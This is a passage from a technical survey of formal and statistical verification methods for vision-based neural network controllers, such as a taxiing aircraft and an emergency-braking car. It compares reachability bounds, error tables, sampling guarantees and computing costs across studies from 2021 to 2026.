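The resulting map covers headings of up to 30 degrees to either side, including some states that could never be safe. An aircraft 9 metres from the centreline and pointing 30 degrees outwards leaves the runway in about half a second, even with perfect estimates, before the camera has taken a second picture. At the same position with a heading of 10 degrees, it drifts another 39 centimetres outwards and then turns back. The aircraft is therefore safe when it is near the middle, pointing inwards, or pointing outwards with enough room to turn. The map labels all other cells "potentially unsafe",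 whether they lead off the runway or the bounds were too loose to prove them safe. The share of cells left undecided therefore can't be read from the map and compared with later systems.

The second property is that the controller brings the aircraft close to the centreline. The starting set covered every position from −10 to 10 metres and every heading from −10 to 10 degrees, about 5,200 cells. The computed set of cells the aircraft could be in shrank over 16 seconds, or 16 pictures, and then stopped changing. Each later step leads back into the same set, so this result has no time limit.

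Cai and colleagues report 22 seconds for the same method and starting set. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion, but it is hard to trace because the 2021 paper doesn't state its time step. In the re-run, the final set had 661 cells, about 4% of the grid.

### How much of the real camera the generator covers

To estimate how many real images the generator can produce, Katz and colleagues used a measure called recall. For each real image y, an optimizer searches the generator's allowed inputs for the closest image it can produce:

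d(y) = min ‖ G(x, z) − y ‖

Recall at a deviation ε is the share of real images with d(y) of at most ε. It rises from 0 to 1 as ε increases, and it rises sooner for a better generator. The Katz slides plot recall against ε to compare two versions of the generator. Finding the nearest image is an optimization over a few inputs, so the ZoPE optimizer can solve it to a chosen precision.

Recall, the share of real images that the generator can produce, is the right measure for a safety proof because the proof doesn't cover real images the generator misses. Precision, the share of generated images that look real, would detect only extra images that no camera would take, which make the proof harder but leave no gap in it.

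But even with high recall, the theorem may not cover the real images, because a real image can be close to a generated one without matching it. Stress tests indicate how much a small difference can matter. Julian and colleagues searched for sequences of pixel changes that would steer the aircraft off the taxiway. The search failed when no pixel could change by more than 0.027, on a scale from 0 to 1, but succeeded in 26 steps when the limit was 0.028. Such a change is barely visible and smaller than the generator's typical pixel error, which Akinwande and colleagues measured as 0.041.

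The two figures aren't directly comparable. The stress tests applied the worst possible change at every step, whereas a generator's errors aren't selected to cause failure. Akinwande and colleagues also set the latent variables to the middle of their range rather than searching for the nearest image, which makes the error look larger. Even so, the generator's errors are about the size at which this controller can fail, and the recall curve can't show whether they are the kind that would make it fail. Other stress tests found that the network was easiest to fool when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two dashes.

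A proof could allow for such differences by adding a small range of pixel noise between the generator and the perception network, which would make all 128 pixels inputs again. Strong and colleagues described how to do this but expected computing time to grow quickly with the amount of noise.

### Coarse bounds and a helpful controller

Reducing the inputs from 128 pixels to four values made a proof possible with existing tools. The bounds were coarse at every step, but the proof succeeded because the controller steers strongly towards the centreline. Each second, the controller shrinks the set of states by more than the analysis enlarges it.

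Cai and colleagues tested how much depends on this by changing one thing at a time. First they doubled the width and height of the cells, quartering their number. For aircraft starting within 9 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of straight ahead, the computed set extended past the edge of the taxiway after 3 seconds, so the proof failed. Then they returned to the fine grid and used a controller that had less training and converged more slowly. This time the aircraft started on one side of the centreline, pointing straight ahead or inwards, and the proof failed at 15 seconds.

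Both proofs failed because of error added by the analysis. Tighter versions of the same analysis, using the same 128-pixel images, later proved both cases safe.

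## Larger perception networks under weaker guarantees, 2022 to 2026

Boeing's experimental taxiing system does the same job as the aircraft in the 2021 proof, but its perception network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and reads the whole 360-by-200-pixel colour frame. That is 216,000 values per image, compared with 128 in the 2021 proof. To get guarantees for networks of this size, several teams measured part of the system instead of bounding the output for every possible image, so what each guarantee covers depends on which part the team measured.

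### How much error a controller can tolerate

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) leaves the network out of the proof. It starts from the controller and calculates how wrong a perception estimate can be before the vehicle is no longer safe. The main test was a simulated electric car that keeps to its lane using LaneNet, an open-source network that takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels (393,216 values).

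The car has to stay within 2 metres of the lane centre. To prove this without a time limit, they required that a tracking error, which combines the car's offset and heading, never grows from one step to the next. They divided offsets of up to 1.2 metres and headings of up to 15 degrees into as many as 160 cells. In each cell i, they fitted a linear formula to at least 300 simulated images to predict the network's typical estimate from the true offset and heading m. An estimate z is allowed if it lies within a distance rᵢ of that prediction:

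‖ z − (Aᵢm + bᵢ) ‖ ≤ rᵢ

An optimizer searches the cell for the closest estimate that would make the tracking error grow, and rᵢ is just below the distance to that estimate. The search involves only the controller and the car's motion, so the network's size doesn't affect it.

The resulting theorem holds as long as every estimate is allowed. Hsieh and colleagues could only measure how often LaneNet's estimates are allowed. On fresh images, over 90% were allowed in several of the 160 cells, but very few were allowed in a band of cells that includes the lane centre.

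These failures come from the requirement rather than the network. Suppose the car points straight ahead and only its offset from the centre counts. A metre from the centre, the controller steers the car back as long as the estimate puts it on the correct side, so the estimate can be wrong by almost a metre. At 10 centimetres, the error must be less than 10 centimetres, and at the centre any error makes the offset grow. Hsieh and colleagues regard these failures as unimportant because the car is already where it should be. That is reasonable, but the theorem still has a gap in the states where a working car spends most of its time.

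They also warn against reading the 90% as a probability of safety. Even if 99% of estimates were allowed and errors were independent, all the estimates in a run of 100 pictures would be allowed only 37% of the time. The theorem no longer applies after a disallowed estimate, but such an estimate doesn't necessarily cause a crash. A second test, on a farm robot that drives between rows of corn using the 18-layer network ResNet-18, showed the same pattern.

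### Replacing the network with a table of its mistakes

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues analyzed Boeing's full-size TaxiNet network by counting its mistakes. They divided the taxiway into five strips, each 3.2 metres wide, and the headings into three ranges of about 23 degrees, which gives 15 states. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images. In 7,035 of these, the aircraft was pointing roughly straight ahead. The network classified 4,748 of them as straight, 2,139 as left and 148 as right, so its measured probabilities for an aircraft pointing straight ahead are 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021.

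A table of such probabilities replaces both the camera and the network. The probability that the aircraft moves from state s to state s′ in one step is

P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, ŝ) · [ f(s, u(ŝ)) = s′ ]

where the sum runs over all possible estimates ŝ, α(s, ŝ) is the measured probability that the network reports ŝ when the true state is s, and u(ŝ) is the steering command for that estimate. The bracket is 1 if that command takes the aircraft to s′ and 0 otherwise.

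The network runs once on each test image to fill in the table. After that, the calculation deals with 15 states, however many weights the network has. On a laptop, Păsăreanu and colleagues needed less than 0.1 seconds to calculate the probability of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps.

That calculation treats the measured probabilities as exact. Including the statistical uncertainty in the table kept the software from getting beyond four steps in two hours.

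The table also makes it easy to test changes to the system. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check that uses the network's internal values to reject doubtful images, and the system takes a new picture after each rejection. The check rejected 18% of the images, and accuracy on the rest rose from 62% to 66% for position and from 70% to 76% for heading.

The number of labelled images needed now depends on the number of states. The image is far larger than in the 2021 proof, but the grid has shrunk from 16,384 cells to 15. At 300 images per cell, the minimum in the lane-keeping study, filling a table for the old grid would take 4.9 million labelled images. A grid with four state variables, each divided into 128 intervals, would take 80 billion.

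### Sampling the starting states

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the learned image generator but samples the vehicle's starting states. For each sampled start, the verifier α,β-CROWN tries to prove that the vehicle stays in its lane for K steps whatever values the generator's latent variables take. The method is "semi-probabilistic" because it covers the worst case for the images but only a random sample of starts.

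If the verifier proves V out of N starts safe, then with confidence 1 − δ

Pr(safe) ≥ V/N − √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

where Pr(safe) is the probability that a new start, drawn from the same distribution, is safe. Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starts. Suppose the verifier proves 1,900 of them safe and δ is 0.05. V/N is then 0.95 and the square root is 0.03, so with 95% confidence at least 92% of starts are safe.

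The formula doesn't contain the number of state variables, so a system with six variables would need no more starts than one with two, although each proof would be harder. This avoids the multiplication of cells that limits every grid method.

Showing a high level of safety this way takes many starts. Reducing the margin from 3 percentage points to 0.1 would take 1.8 million, partly because the formula gives a wider margin than necessary when failures are rare. If the verifier proved all 2,000 starts safe, the formula would give a lower bound of 97%, while the exact calculation for a sample without failures would give 99.85%.

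Bounds still have to pass through the generator and the controller, and Ma and colleagues used greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels, the same size as in 2021, but raised the number of latent variables from two to ten. They tested the method on the taxiing aircraft, on lane following in the driving simulator CARLA, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car in a miniature city.

The controllers were also trained to be easier to verify, with a penalty for wide bounds on the vehicle's offset and more practice on starts that were hard to prove safe. This raised the guaranteed share of safe starts well above what controllers from three earlier methods achieved. In 100 simulated runs per task, the new controllers drove about as well as the earlier ones.

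The guarantee assumes that every real image lies within some distance ε of an image the generator can produce. The theorem accounts for this distance by adding ε to the range of the generated images, but the paper gives no value for ε. The value would matter most for the racing car, because Ma and colleagues adapted its generator from the CARLA one using only 400 hand-labelled photographs.

### Stand-in controllers and compressed images

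In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) verified small stand-ins for the image-based controllers that drive the system. The image-based controllers had 10 or 12 convolutional layers and took a 64-by-64-pixel image and a velocity as input. The researchers trained the stand-ins, which had two layers of 20 neurons, to give the same commands from the exact state. An ordinary reachability tool can handle the stand-ins because they involve no images, but the analysis must still account for the difference between the two controllers.

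For a swinging pendulum, they divided the starting states into 64 regions and simulated 60 starts in each, once with the image controller and once with the stand-in. For every start, they recorded the largest gap between the two trajectories. A statistical method called conformal prediction then bounds the gap for new starts. For 95% confidence, the bound is the third largest of the 60 recorded gaps (rank 0.95 × 61, rounded up to 58). The software widens the stand-in's reachable set by that amount.

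The method was applied to the pendulum (two state variables, 30 steps), an underpowered car climbing a hill (two state variables, 60 steps), and pole balancing (four state variables, 20 steps). Each task took about six hours. The method verified between 72% and 79% of the cells that appeared safe in simulation. At least 97.9% of the cells it declared safe were also safe in simulation.

A second version measures the difference in commands instead of trajectories and widens the range of commands at every step. It verified only 27% to 72% of the safe cells, probably because each widening enlarges the set the next step starts from. The first version adds its allowance only once, after the analysis.

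The theorem in the paper is too strong. It states that, with 95% probability, the widened set contains every trajectory of the image controller starting anywhere in the region. Conformal prediction supports that probability only for the trajectory from one new start drawn at random, and this weaker guarantee can hold even if a few percent of the starts in the region lead to trajectories far outside the set. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues do acknowledge that sampling weakens the exhaustive guarantee of formal verification.

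Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, compressed the images with a variational autoencoder. Its encoder reduces each image to a code of eight numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Joining the decoder to the controller gives a network with eight inputs, and α,β-CROWN can bound the network's commands over a whole region of codes.

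The regions come from grouping sampled codes by the command that belongs to each image, such as a slight turn in one direction. The proof shows that every code in a region, including those between the samples, leads to a command in the expected range. Retraining the autoencoder on altered images extends the method to brightness changes and motion blur.

This proof covers single images, not a closed loop. The codes have no fixed link to position or speed, so the result can't be combined with a model of the dynamics. The 2021 generator, by contrast, takes the aircraft's position as an input. The method also assumes that rebuilding an image barely changes the command, with a target of about 1%. Parameshwaran and Wang built each region from codes within two standard deviations of the average, so the proof probably doesn't cover unusual images.

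| Work | Image size | State variables | Reported cost | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues | 512 by 256, colour | 3 | One optimization per cell | All future steps, while every estimate is an allowed one |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | 360 by 200, colour | 2, in 15 states | Under 0.1 s for 30 steps | A probability of leaving the taxiway, if the table is right |
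| Ma and colleagues | 8 by 16, grey | 2 for taxiing | 2,000 proofs | A minimum share of safe starts, for all images from the generator |
| Geng, Baldauf and colleagues | 64 by 64 | 2 to 4 | About 6 hours per task | 95% confidence for a random start |

### Data that match the conditions of use

The argument for accepting these weaker guarantees is that the 2021 proof also relied on data, since only measurements connect its generator to the real camera. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the actual network at full resolution, and a probability for that network may matter more to someone deciding whether to use the system than a theorem about an imitation camera. An error table also gives a useful answer for a system that sometimes fails, whereas a worst-case proof would leave that system's cells undecided.

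But measured errors apply only to conditions like those in the data. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, showed how much this matters by splitting the Boeing images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet's heading estimate fell in the correct range for 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. They then calculated the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far within 40 steps, taking the worst case over starts that are centred and straight at least 90% of the time:

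| Images used for the error table | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright | 3.0% |
| Dark | 55.1% |
| Both together | 30.7% |

A developer with only bright images would report a 3% risk for an aircraft that can fail more than half the time in the dark. Pooling the images gives a risk of 30.7%, which is far from the figure for either lighting condition. Making a separate table for each condition solves this problem, and the main calculation for both conditions took 80 seconds on a laptop.

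Watson and colleagues also extended the result to longer journeys. If the probability of failure is at most ε in any stretch of 20 steps, it is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ over k stretches. In bright light, with suitable starting conditions, they proved the 20-step bound for ε = 0.01, and the bound for the whole journey passes 50% after 69 stretches. If the light can switch between bright and dark in any order, ε is 0.306 and the bound passes 50% after two stretches. These bounds are not tight, and Watson and colleagues advise against taking the exact probabilities too seriously because their model of the aircraft is coarse.

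Separate tables help only with conditions that someone has thought to label, and they can still miss rare mistakes. TaxiNet classified none of the 629 images taken at the far right of the taxiway as "left of centre", so the table gives that mistake a probability of zero, although the true rate could be almost 0.5% at 95% confidence. Using the table also assumes that errors are independent from one image to the next, but a patch of glare could cause errors in several consecutive images that all push the aircraft the same way.

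*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* separately addresses whether the data match the conditions of use. Its method builds an error model from one set of runs, proves a guarantee for that model, and then checks the guarantee against data from the place where the system will operate. This check could detect a difference as large as that between bright and dark conditions, provided the new data include dark conditions.

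## Emergency braking, 2024 to 2025: errors that build up over control steps

Coarse bounds were enough for the 2021 proof because its controller steered strongly towards the centreline. Cai and colleagues, who posted their work in 2024 and published it in April 2025, tightened the analysis so that it could handle larger images and networks with convolutional and transformer layers. They kept the learned generator, the grid and the worst-case guarantee, but changed how the analysis gets from one set of states to the next.

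### Bounding the next state directly

The 2021 method's one-step error comes from bounding the steering command separately from the state. Suppose an aircraft's heading is 2 to 4 degrees off, and the controller removes half of that deviation every second. The correction is then 1 to 2 degrees. Separate bounds give a deviation after one second of anywhere from 0 degrees (2 minus 2) to 3 degrees (4 minus 1). The true range is only 1 to 2 degrees, because the correction is always half the deviation.

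The remedy is to compose the dynamics with the joined network as one more layer, so that the verifier bounds the next state instead of the command. In the example, it would bound θ − θ/2, whose terms partly cancel because both contain the same θ.

The extra layer is easy to add when the dynamics are linear, but it didn't work for the taxiing aircraft because its dynamics contain the tangent of the steering angle. The first rough bounds that α,β-CROWN computed for this angle went beyond 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite, so the bounds on the next state were infinite too.

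Cai and colleagues therefore composed the aircraft's system in a second way, using nnenum, a tool that computes a network's outputs exactly. It passes the whole set of inputs through the network layer by layer. If a neuron's input has the same sign across the entire set, the ReLU is linear there and adds no error. Otherwise, nnenum splits the set in two where the sign changes. Each final piece is a "star set", a region of inputs with a linear formula that turns them into outputs, so each state stays linked to its own steering angle. The software then applies the dynamics to each piece, replacing the sine and tangent with straight lines and adding a bound on the resulting error.

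Exact analysis suits only small ReLU networks. Each neuron whose sign can vary may double the number of pieces to analyze, so 20 such neurons can produce about a million pieces. The method also requires activation functions made of straight segments. The braking car's generator ends in a hyperbolic tangent, which is a smooth curve, so exact analysis can't be used on it at any size.

### Rounding less often

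Rounding the computed set out to whole grid cells after every control step causes error that builds up over multiple steps, and composition doesn't remove it. Unrolling joins several control steps into one large network (generator, controller, dynamics, then the same again) and rounds only the final result. Each additional step adds another copy of the networks and a new set of latent variables, since the surroundings may change between pictures. The aircraft's network has four inputs for one step and six for two. The analysis also has to check the intermediate states so that it doesn't miss a crash before the final step.

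On the taxiing aircraft, the improvements looked like this:

| Test | 2021 method | Composition | Composition, two steps unrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells reached from one cell after 2 seconds | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Cells in the final set | 661 | 383 | 240 |
| Coarser grid | Failed | Failed | Proved safe |
| Slower controller | Failed | Proved safe | Proved safe |

For the aircraft, composition removed 278 cells from the final set and unrolling removed another 143, so one-step error was the larger problem. For the braking car, the larger problem was error that built up over control steps.

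### The braking car

The car drives towards a stopped vehicle and has to halt before hitting it. Its state is the distance d, up to 60 metres, and its speed v, up to 30 metres per second:

d(k+1) = d(k) − v(k)Δt

v(k+1) = v(k) − a(k)Δt

Δt is 0.05 seconds, so the camera takes 20 pictures per second. The deceleration is a = 2.53 + 5.40u metres per second squared, where u is a braking command between 0 and 1, so the car slows down even with no braking. Akinwande and colleagues read these constants from the released model. Cai and colleagues print 0.009u + 0.0042 instead, which matches if it means the speed lost in each step as a fraction of 30 metres per second.

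The generator takes the distance and four latent variables and produces an image of 32 by 32 pixels. A perception network estimates the distance from this image, and a controller with two layers of 400 and 300 ReLUs uses the estimate and the car's true speed to choose u. One version of the system uses grey images (1,024 values) and has eight convolutional layers in the generator and perception network together. The other uses colour images (3,072 values, or 24 times as many as the aircraft's 128) and has 22 convolutional layers and two self-attention layers, the main component of transformers. Akinwande and colleagues count 430,000 parameters in the first version's generator and 3.86 million in the second's.

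The grid has 100 by 100 cells, each covering 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed. Cai and colleagues first simulated 5,000 random starts in every cell. In the grey version, 3,463 of the 10,000 cells contained at least one start that led to a crash. Many of these crashes were unavoidable, since stopping from 30 metres per second takes about 57 metres even at full braking.

They then worked out which cells the car could reach from each cell. They ran simulations to see where the car usually ended up, and used α,β-CROWN to try to prove that it couldn't end up anywhere else. If the attempt failed, they enlarged the target area and tried again. As in 2021, they finished by working backwards from the unsafe cells, so the guarantee has no time limit.

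Analyzing one step at a time proved none of the 10,000 cells safe. Unrolling two steps proved 384 safe. Unrolling three proved 2,669 safe and left 3,868 (38.7%) undecided. The 2021 method would also have proved none safe, since the one-step version already includes composition.

### A crawling car 60 metres from the obstacle

Surprisingly, the one-step analysis fails even on the easiest cell on the grid, a corner cell where the car is between 59.4 and 60 metres from the obstacle and moving at no more than 0.3 metres per second. Even without braking, the car stops within three control steps and moves less than 3 centimetres.

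In one step of 0.05 seconds, the car travels at most 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 metres. The nearest possible position is therefore 59.385 metres, which is 0.015 metres inside the neighbouring cell. Rounding adds that whole cell, so the set now starts at 58.8 metres.

Rounding also cancels the car's loss of speed. A car that starts the step at 0.3 metres per second and doesn't brake ends it at about 0.17. That speed is still in the bottom row of the grid, which covers 0 to 0.3, so the next step again has to allow for a car moving at 0.3. The same thing then happens from 58.8 metres. In the analysis, the set moves 0.6 metres closer to the obstacle every 0.05 seconds, equivalent to 12 metres per second, and reaches it after about 5 seconds.

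The dynamics determine how much braking is needed to avoid this. Rounding returns the fastest car to the top of its row, so braking has a lasting effect only if it slows the car by a full row, 0.3 metres per second, before the next rounding. With one step, that requires a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, a braking command of 64%. With two steps it requires 3, a command of about 9%, and Cai and colleagues could prove the corner cell safe. With three steps it requires only 2, less than the car's deceleration without braking. That probably explains much of the jump from 384 cells to 2,669.

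### Why slower control is easier to prove

Unrolling more than three steps made the network too large to analyze in a reasonable time, so Cai and colleagues tried lowering the control frequency, which also lengthens the time between roundings. As expected, the car braked slightly worse with fewer pictures per second. The number of cells with a simulated crash rose from 3,463 at 20 pictures per second to 3,521 at 10 and 3,617 at 5. But with three steps unrolled, the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 7.4% and then 3.5%.

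Arranging all nine results by the time between roundings shows a clear pattern:

| Time between roundings | Control frequency and steps unrolled | Braking needed to drop one row | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 Hz, one step | 6 m/s² | 0 |
| 0.10 s | 20 Hz, two steps | 3 m/s² | 384 |
| 0.10 s | 10 Hz, one step | 3 m/s² | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 Hz, three steps | 2 m/s² | 2,669 |
| 0.20 s | 10 Hz, two steps | 1.5 m/s² | 2,892 |
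| 0.20 s | 5 Hz, one step | 1.5 m/s² | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | 10 Hz, three steps | 1 m/s² | 5,739 |
| 0.40 s | 5 Hz, two steps | 0.75 m/s² | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | 5 Hz, three steps | 0.5 m/s² | 6,035 |

The paper's appendix swaps the labels for 5 Hz and 20 Hz. The order used here matches the main text and figures of the version Cai and colleagues published.

The number of proved cells depends almost entirely on the time between roundings. Two steps at 20 Hz and one step at 10 Hz give nearly the same result, although the first uses twice as many network evaluations. This supports Cai and colleagues' diagnosis that multi-step error is the main reason cells stay undecided.

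A finer grid would have a similar effect. To give one-step analysis at 20 Hz the same rounding as three steps at 10 Hz, the cells would have to be six times smaller in each direction. At the one-step rate, the resulting 360,000 cells would take about 4,500 hours to compute, compared with 374 hours for the three-step analysis. Slowing the controller takes much less computing, but the proof then applies to a car with a slower controller, not the original car. A designer might accept that, since going to 10 Hz adds only 58 unsafe cells.

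### Cells that are safe whatever the camera sees

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues found that 1,105 of the 3,868 undecided cells can be proved safe without analysing the network. The controller's last layer keeps the braking command between 0 and 1, so the car always decelerates at 2.53 metres per second squared or more. From 10 metres per second it stops within about 20 metres, even if the network never commands any braking. Any cell with enough room to stop this way is safe regardless of the images.

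Safety is hard to prove for these 1,105 cells because the analysis did not preserve a simple fact about the car's motion. The images and networks can't be the cause.

Applied to the whole grid, the same test shows that about 3,775 cells are safe, almost exactly the total of the 1,105 cells and the 2,669 that the three-step analysis proved safe at 20 Hz. A cell that passes the test can't be among those with a simulated crash, so practically all of the 2,669 must pass it too. In those cells, the car would stop even if its perception network ignored the camera, so the 20 Hz proof, though formally correct, is hardly a result about vision.

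The proofs at lower frequencies do depend on the controller. Verification over three steps at 10 Hz proved 5,739 cells safe, about 2,000 more than the test can account for. The car has to brake in these extra cells, so the bounds on the generator and the perception network must have been tight enough to show that it does.

Akinwande and colleagues' other techniques in *Closing the Loop* settled only 11 more of the undecided cells, leaving 2,752. Loose network bounds could also have contributed to the failure to settle the rest, because whether a car in one of those cells stops in time depends on its network. A later method proved all but one of the original 3,868 cells safe, so the cells themselves did not cause the failure.

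### Steering without a fixed control frequency

The taxiing aircraft has the same difficulty at high frequencies. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, applied a fixed-frequency method similar to the 2021 one to the same grid of 16,384 cells. They measured how much of the state space it could show to be safe:

| Control frequency | Share shown to be safe |
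|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 90% |
| 2 Hz | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 76% |
| 100 Hz | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |

The rounding happens 100 times a second. Each cell is 17 centimetres wide, so adding one column per step is equivalent to a sideways speed of 17 metres per second, while the aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second.

The last row uses a new method, in which the steering angle changes continuously with the aircraft's position instead of staying fixed between pictures. Reachability tools for continuous motion can't process a large neural network, so ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the network in each cell with a simple formula:

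φ = A₁p + A₂θ + b + w

Here p is the distance from the centreline, θ is the heading error and φ is the steering angle. The numbers A₁, A₂ and b come from fitting a flat surface to the network's sampled commands, and w is an error that may take any value in a fixed range. CORA, a standard tool, then follows the aircraft's motion for a whole time step before any rounding. Rounding no longer has to happen every time the controller acts, even when the control frequency is high.

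The formula must also hold everywhere the aircraft goes during the time step, which may be outside the original cell. The software first estimates this region from simulated trajectories and adds a margin. If CORA finds that the aircraft could leave the region, the software enlarges it further and refits the formula.

But the range for w comes from samples, so the real network could exceed it at points that weren't sampled. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to rule this out with nnenum and α,β-CROWN, but neither tool could settle the question for about 80% of the cells. Most of the α,β-CROWN runs reached the 12-hour time limit. In the cells that could be checked, the network usually stayed within the range, but in a few it exceeded the range by around 5%. With all the ranges widened by 10%, the share of safe states was still 83%.

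The 84% is therefore a promising estimate, not yet a proof. The fixed-frequency figures are also estimates because they use the same sampled ranges. The method reduces rounding error but leaves a harder question about the network itself unanswered. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues suspected that the tools had difficulty because each query compares the network's output with a formula that also contains its input, whereas the tools normally check outputs against fixed limits.

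The queries became a benchmark in an annual contest for verification software (*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, 2024). Another of the contest's benchmarks uses image generators like the braking car's, with images of up to 64 by 64 pixels. The task is to check whether a second network can recover the correct distance from each generated image, with no control loop involved.

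### Colour images and transformer layers

Cai and colleagues also analyzed the colour version of the braking car, but only at 10 Hz. The results were almost the same as for the grey version:

| Result at 10 Hz | Grey, convolutional | Colour, transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with a simulated crash | 3,521 | 3,517 |
| Proved safe, one step | 390 | 390 |
| Proved safe, two steps | 2,892 | 2,890 |
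| Proved safe, three steps | 5,739 | 5,707 |
| Undecided after three steps | 7.4% | 7.8% |

In the first reachability analysis of a closed loop with convolutional and transformer layers, tripling the number of image values and using a generator with nine times as many parameters hardly changed how many cells could be proved safe. Taken at face value, this suggests that something other than image size limits these proofs.

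There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. First, the numbers in the first two rows of proved cells are below what the car's minimum deceleration alone could justify, so matching results there reveal little about the networks. Second, the images vary little. During training, the four latent variables came from a standard normal distribution, whose values mostly lie between −2 and 2, but the proof allows only values between −0.01 and 0.01. A single latent variable falls in this range in less than 1% of random draws, and all four do in only about one in 250 million.

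At each distance, the proof therefore covers only nearly identical images. A wider latent range would make the generator produce more varied images and would probably loosen the bounds on the braking command. Cai and colleagues say their method would need further improvements to handle wider latent ranges, more latent variables, higher resolution or more state variables.

### Computing cost

The hours below are totals across several machines with different processors, so small differences between them mean little.

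| Steps unrolled | Taxiing | Braking, convolutional | Braking, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 h | 125 h | 2,631 h |
| Two | 3,955 h | 169 h | 3,113 h |
| Three | Not attempted | 374 h | 3,609 h |

In their appendix, Cai and colleagues give the 125 and 374 hours as computing times for the 10 Hz car, but Akinwande and colleagues give the 374 hours for the 20 Hz car. Both cars use the same networks, so the difference between their times may be small.

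The aircraft has by far the smallest images, yet its two-step analysis took longer than any other in the table because the analysis is exact. Exact analysis splits the set into pieces, and the number of pieces can double with every neuron whose sign isn't fixed. Going from one step to two multiplied the aircraft's time by 77. Bound propagation doesn't split the set this way, and the same change raised the convolutional car's time by only a third.

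The size and type of network affected verification time much more than they affected the number of proved cells. Verifying the transformer car took 21 times as long as verifying the convolutional one with one step, and almost 10 times as long with three steps (about 22 minutes per cell instead of a little over 2). Verifying the whole transformer system would take a single machine about five months.

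These totals are for two state variables. With four variables, each divided into 100 intervals, even the fastest analysis of the braking car (45 seconds per cell) would take about 1.25 million hours.

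## Images or dynamics: measuring the source of loose bounds, 2025 to 2026

Cai and colleagues rounded less often, which let them decide about 61% of their braking grid at 20 pictures per second, and more than 90% once they slowed the controller down. But their images barely varied and the car's dynamics were linear, so the experiment was a weak test of how either would affect a harder proof. Geng and colleagues, in work first posted in December 2025 and revised in 2026, measured how much of the looseness comes from the images and how much from the dynamics. In their tests, the images caused most of it, except when the set of states was very small.

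### One image per state

Their four simulated tasks all have a horizon of 20 control steps:

| Task | Starting set | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Cart position 0 to 0.6, cart velocity −0.2 to 0.2, pole angle 0.06 to 0.12 radians, angular velocity −0.2 to 0.2 | The pole never tilts more than 12 degrees |
| MountainCar | Position −0.6 to 0.45, velocity 0 to 0.07 | The car reaches the hilltop at 0.45 |
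| Pendulum | Angle 1 to 2 radians, angular velocity 4.5 to 5 | The angle falls to 0.15 radians or less |
| Braking, in the driving simulator CARLA | Distance 6 to 8 m, speed 6 to 6.4 m/s, brake gain 8 to 10 m/s², base deceleration 0.3 to 0.55 m/s² | The car doesn't crash and stops within 3.5 m of the obstacle |

The starting sets are small. The braking task's starting set covers about the same range of distances and speeds as 4.5 of the 10,000 cells in the 2024 grid.

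The surrogate, which Geng and colleagues call a deterministic world model, has no latent variables. It takes two state variables and outputs one greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels (9,216 values). Three fully connected layers of 32, 64 and 432 units produce three images of 12 by 12 pixels, and three convolutional layers then each double the width and height. The fully connected layers have 30,288 parameters and the convolutional layers have 845, about 31,000 in total.

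The controller maps pixels directly to a command and has about 37,000 parameters. Two convolutional layers with 133 parameters shrink the image to 24 by 24 values, and two fully connected layers with 36,993 parameters turn these into one number.

Parameter counts understate the size of the verification problem for these networks, because a convolutional layer reuses the same few weights across the image. Together the two networks have about 31,000 ReLUs, 30 times as many as the taxiing aircraft's joined network, although the aircraft's generator alone had 232,000 parameters.

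Two losses train the surrogate. One compares the generated image Î with the real image I, pixel by pixel, and gives extra weight to pixels that affect the controller. To find those pixels, the software slides a blank patch across each image and records how much the command changes. The other loss compares the commands that the controller C gives for the two images. The sum to minimize is

(1/HW) Σ wᵢⱼ ( Îᵢⱼ − Iᵢⱼ )² + λ ‖ C(Î) − C(I) ‖²

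where H and W are the height and width of the image, wᵢⱼ is the weight of a pixel and λ is 0.1. On MountainCar, adding the loss on commands reduced the average error in the command from 0.248 to 0.018, on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap between simulated runs with the surrogate and with the real camera fell from 3.05% of the state range to 0.07%.

With λ at 100, the image errors were 3 to 11 times as large as with λ at 0, but the simulated runs stayed close to the real ones. Geng and colleagues point out that a surrogate trained this way fits the controller rather than the camera. Because both losses depend on the controller, a developer who retrains the controller should probably retrain the surrogate too.

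### Three tubes from the same box

A reachable tube is the sequence of reachable sets over the whole horizon. To compute one, the software starts from a box of states, bounds the command over that box, and passes the box and the range of commands through the dynamics with interval arithmetic to get the next box. The software doesn't round anything to a grid, so the error that carried a crawling car across 60 metres can't occur. But like the 2021 method, it bounds the command separately from the state.

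Geng and colleagues built three tubes from each starting box. The true tube is the narrowest one that contains 4,096 simulated trajectories. The full tube is the verifier's result. For the dynamics-only tube, they replaced the verifier's range of commands with the range they found by running the networks on a dense grid of states, for example 64 by 64. That range has almost no excess, so nearly all of this tube's extra width comes from the interval arithmetic in the dynamics.

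If W is the average width of a tube, the share of the excess width due to the image part is

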